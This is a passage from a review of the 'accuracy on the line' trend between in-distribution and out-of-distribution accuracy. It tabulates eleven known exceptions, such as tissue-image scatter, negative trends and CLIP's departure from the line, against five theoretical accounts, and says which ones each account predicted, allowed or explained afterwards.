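| VinDr-CXR | 0.855 | 0.861 |
| CheXpert | 0.851 | 0.869 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.844 | 0.887 |
| RSNA | 0.311 | 0.291 |
| Average | 0.715 | 0.727 |

ID performance is slightly better on average, but it requires labels. The more relevant claim is that the score also predicts which models lie above or below the line. The paper is inconsistent about how well it does this, reporting correlations with the deviations from the line of 0.41 to 0.51 in the main text but 0.66 to 0.75 in the appendix for the same three datasets.

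The evidence from 27 ImageNet models has a similar problem. After controlling for ImageNet accuracy, the score still correlates with OOD accuracy on five shifts, with correlations ranging from 0.95 on ObjectNet down to 0.66 on ImageNet-C. Mahbub and Biswas cite these results as evidence that the correlation grows with the severity of the shift, but elsewhere they describe it as shrinking with severity. The score may well capture something that ID accuracy misses, but these results aren't reliable enough to count as another exception that a theory should explain.

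### Comparing the accounts

The next table compares eleven exceptions with five accounts of the trend. "Ruled out" means the exception contradicts the account's assumptions or theorems. "Allowed" means the account is compatible with the exception but gives no reason to expect it. "Explained afterwards" means researchers applied the account after seeing the exception. "Predicted, then tested" means the account implied a result that someone then checked. Years are publication years.

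| Exception | Difficulty (2019) | Similar errors (2020) | Gaussian data (2021) | Spurious features (2020) | Label noise (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp bend on ImageNet-A (2020) | allowed | allowed | explained afterwards | allowed | allowed |
| Scatter on tissue images (2021) | ruled out | allowed | explained afterwards | explained afterwards | allowed |
| Scatter with independent pixel noise (2021) | ruled out | allowed | predicted, then tested | allowed | allowed |
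| Pretrained models off the line (2021) | ruled out | predicted, then tested | explained afterwards | allowed | allowed |
| Vertical line at high ID accuracy (2021, 2022) | allowed | allowed | allowed | explained afterwards | allowed |
| Flat line at low OOD accuracy (2022) | allowed | allowed | allowed | explained afterwards | allowed |
| Negative trend across epochs (2022) | ruled out | allowed | allowed | explained afterwards | allowed |
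| Negative trend on selected images (2022, 2025) | ruled out | allowed | allowed | explained afterwards | allowed |
| Curve between subpopulations (2023) | ruled out | allowed | allowed | predicted, then tested | allowed |
| Scatter when label rules change in tabular data (2023) | ruled out | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Negative trend with noisy satellite labels (2025) | ruled out | allowed | allowed | allowed | predicted, then tested |

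The difficulty column applies to models that differ in a single skill. If they differed in two, scatter and negative trends would be possible. A single skill could produce the bend on ImageNet-A, but not if difficulty is normally distributed. A vertical line is possible if the ID test is so easy that nearly every model passes it, because ID accuracy then stops rising with skill. The slope can also be so close to zero that the line looks flat.

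Sampling error probably doesn't reconcile the scatter on tissue images with a single skill, even though there are only ten OOD slides. Averaging ten runs would have removed most of the luck that differs from run to run, but R² did not improve. If an architecture reliably does badly on certain slides, it differs from the others in more than skill.

For similar errors, the condition that fails on the tissue images is the one on the shift, since the models' ID errors are as similar as Mania and Sra's argument requires. Suppose two models both have 95% ID accuracy, but the first has 50% OOD accuracy and the second has 95%. In-distribution, the second model can be right where the first is wrong on at most 5% of patches, because the first is wrong on only 5%. At the new hospital, such patches must make up at least 95 − 50 = 45% of the total. Their share has grown at least ninefold, whereas the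 ImageNetV2 constants would let it grow only to about 8.5%. The table entry is still "allowed" because nobody could have known this without labels from the new hospital.

The classification in the cell for pretrained models is based on Mania and Sra's guess that CLIP makes different errors from earlier models, which Andreassen and colleagues later confirmed. This is generous to the theory, because CLIP still made unusual errors after further training had brought it back close to the line.

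The Gaussian cell for pixel noise needs a qualification, because Miller and colleagues present the theory and the measurements together and meant the theory to explain the scatter with independent noise. They predicted that noise with the same covariance as the images would restore the trend, and then tested that prediction.

The Gaussian explanation for tissue images came in 2023, when Kim and colleagues restored the linear relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy by adapting the models to the new hospital. They compared the features directly only for noisy CIFAR-10 images, so the evidence for tissue images is indirect.

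The Gaussian model may account for negative trends across epochs better than its table cell indicates. If noise is equally strong in every direction, the slope α/γ is positive, so a negative trend is impossible. With unequal noise, weakening a ridge penalty can raise ID accuracy and lower OOD accuracy. Training a linear layer for more epochs has roughly the same effect as weakening the penalty. The model could therefore produce the negative trend that Teney and colleagues found without any spurious feature, but only if the covariance of the tissue features changes in a particular way. Nobody seems to have checked whether it does.

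Spurious features are the usual explanation for negative trends. Nagarajan and colleagues published their theory of spurious features in October 2020, almost two years before the first version of the experimental paper by Teney and colleagues. But the theory doesn't predict how OOD accuracy varies with ID accuracy across a collection of models.

Teney and colleagues address that question, but they present their theorem alongside the experiments and don't identify the spurious feature in the tissue images. Stain colour is a natural candidate. One could test this by retraining the networks with colour jitter and checking whether the decline across epochs disappears.

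The curved relationship between accuracies on different subpopulations more plausibly counts as a prediction, because the curvature changed when Liang and colleagues changed the strength of the spurious correlation. Class balance may account for part of the effect.

Label noise is marked "allowed" in almost every row because the theory is newer than most of the exceptions and nobody seems to have applied it to them. It did lead to a successful prediction on the satellite images, though with half the labels corrupted and a spurious link between region and label. With clean labels, the same link gave a positive trend, so the spurious-feature cell in that row is marked only "allowed".

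None of the five accounts predicted the scatter in the tabular data. Liu and colleagues attribute it to changes in how labels depend on inputs, which most of the five accounts exclude by assumption or don't address.

Of the four successful predictions, only the guess about CLIP's errors has been tested by researchers other than those who proposed it. For each of the other three, the theory and the experiment appear in the same paper, so the researchers could adjust one to fit the other.
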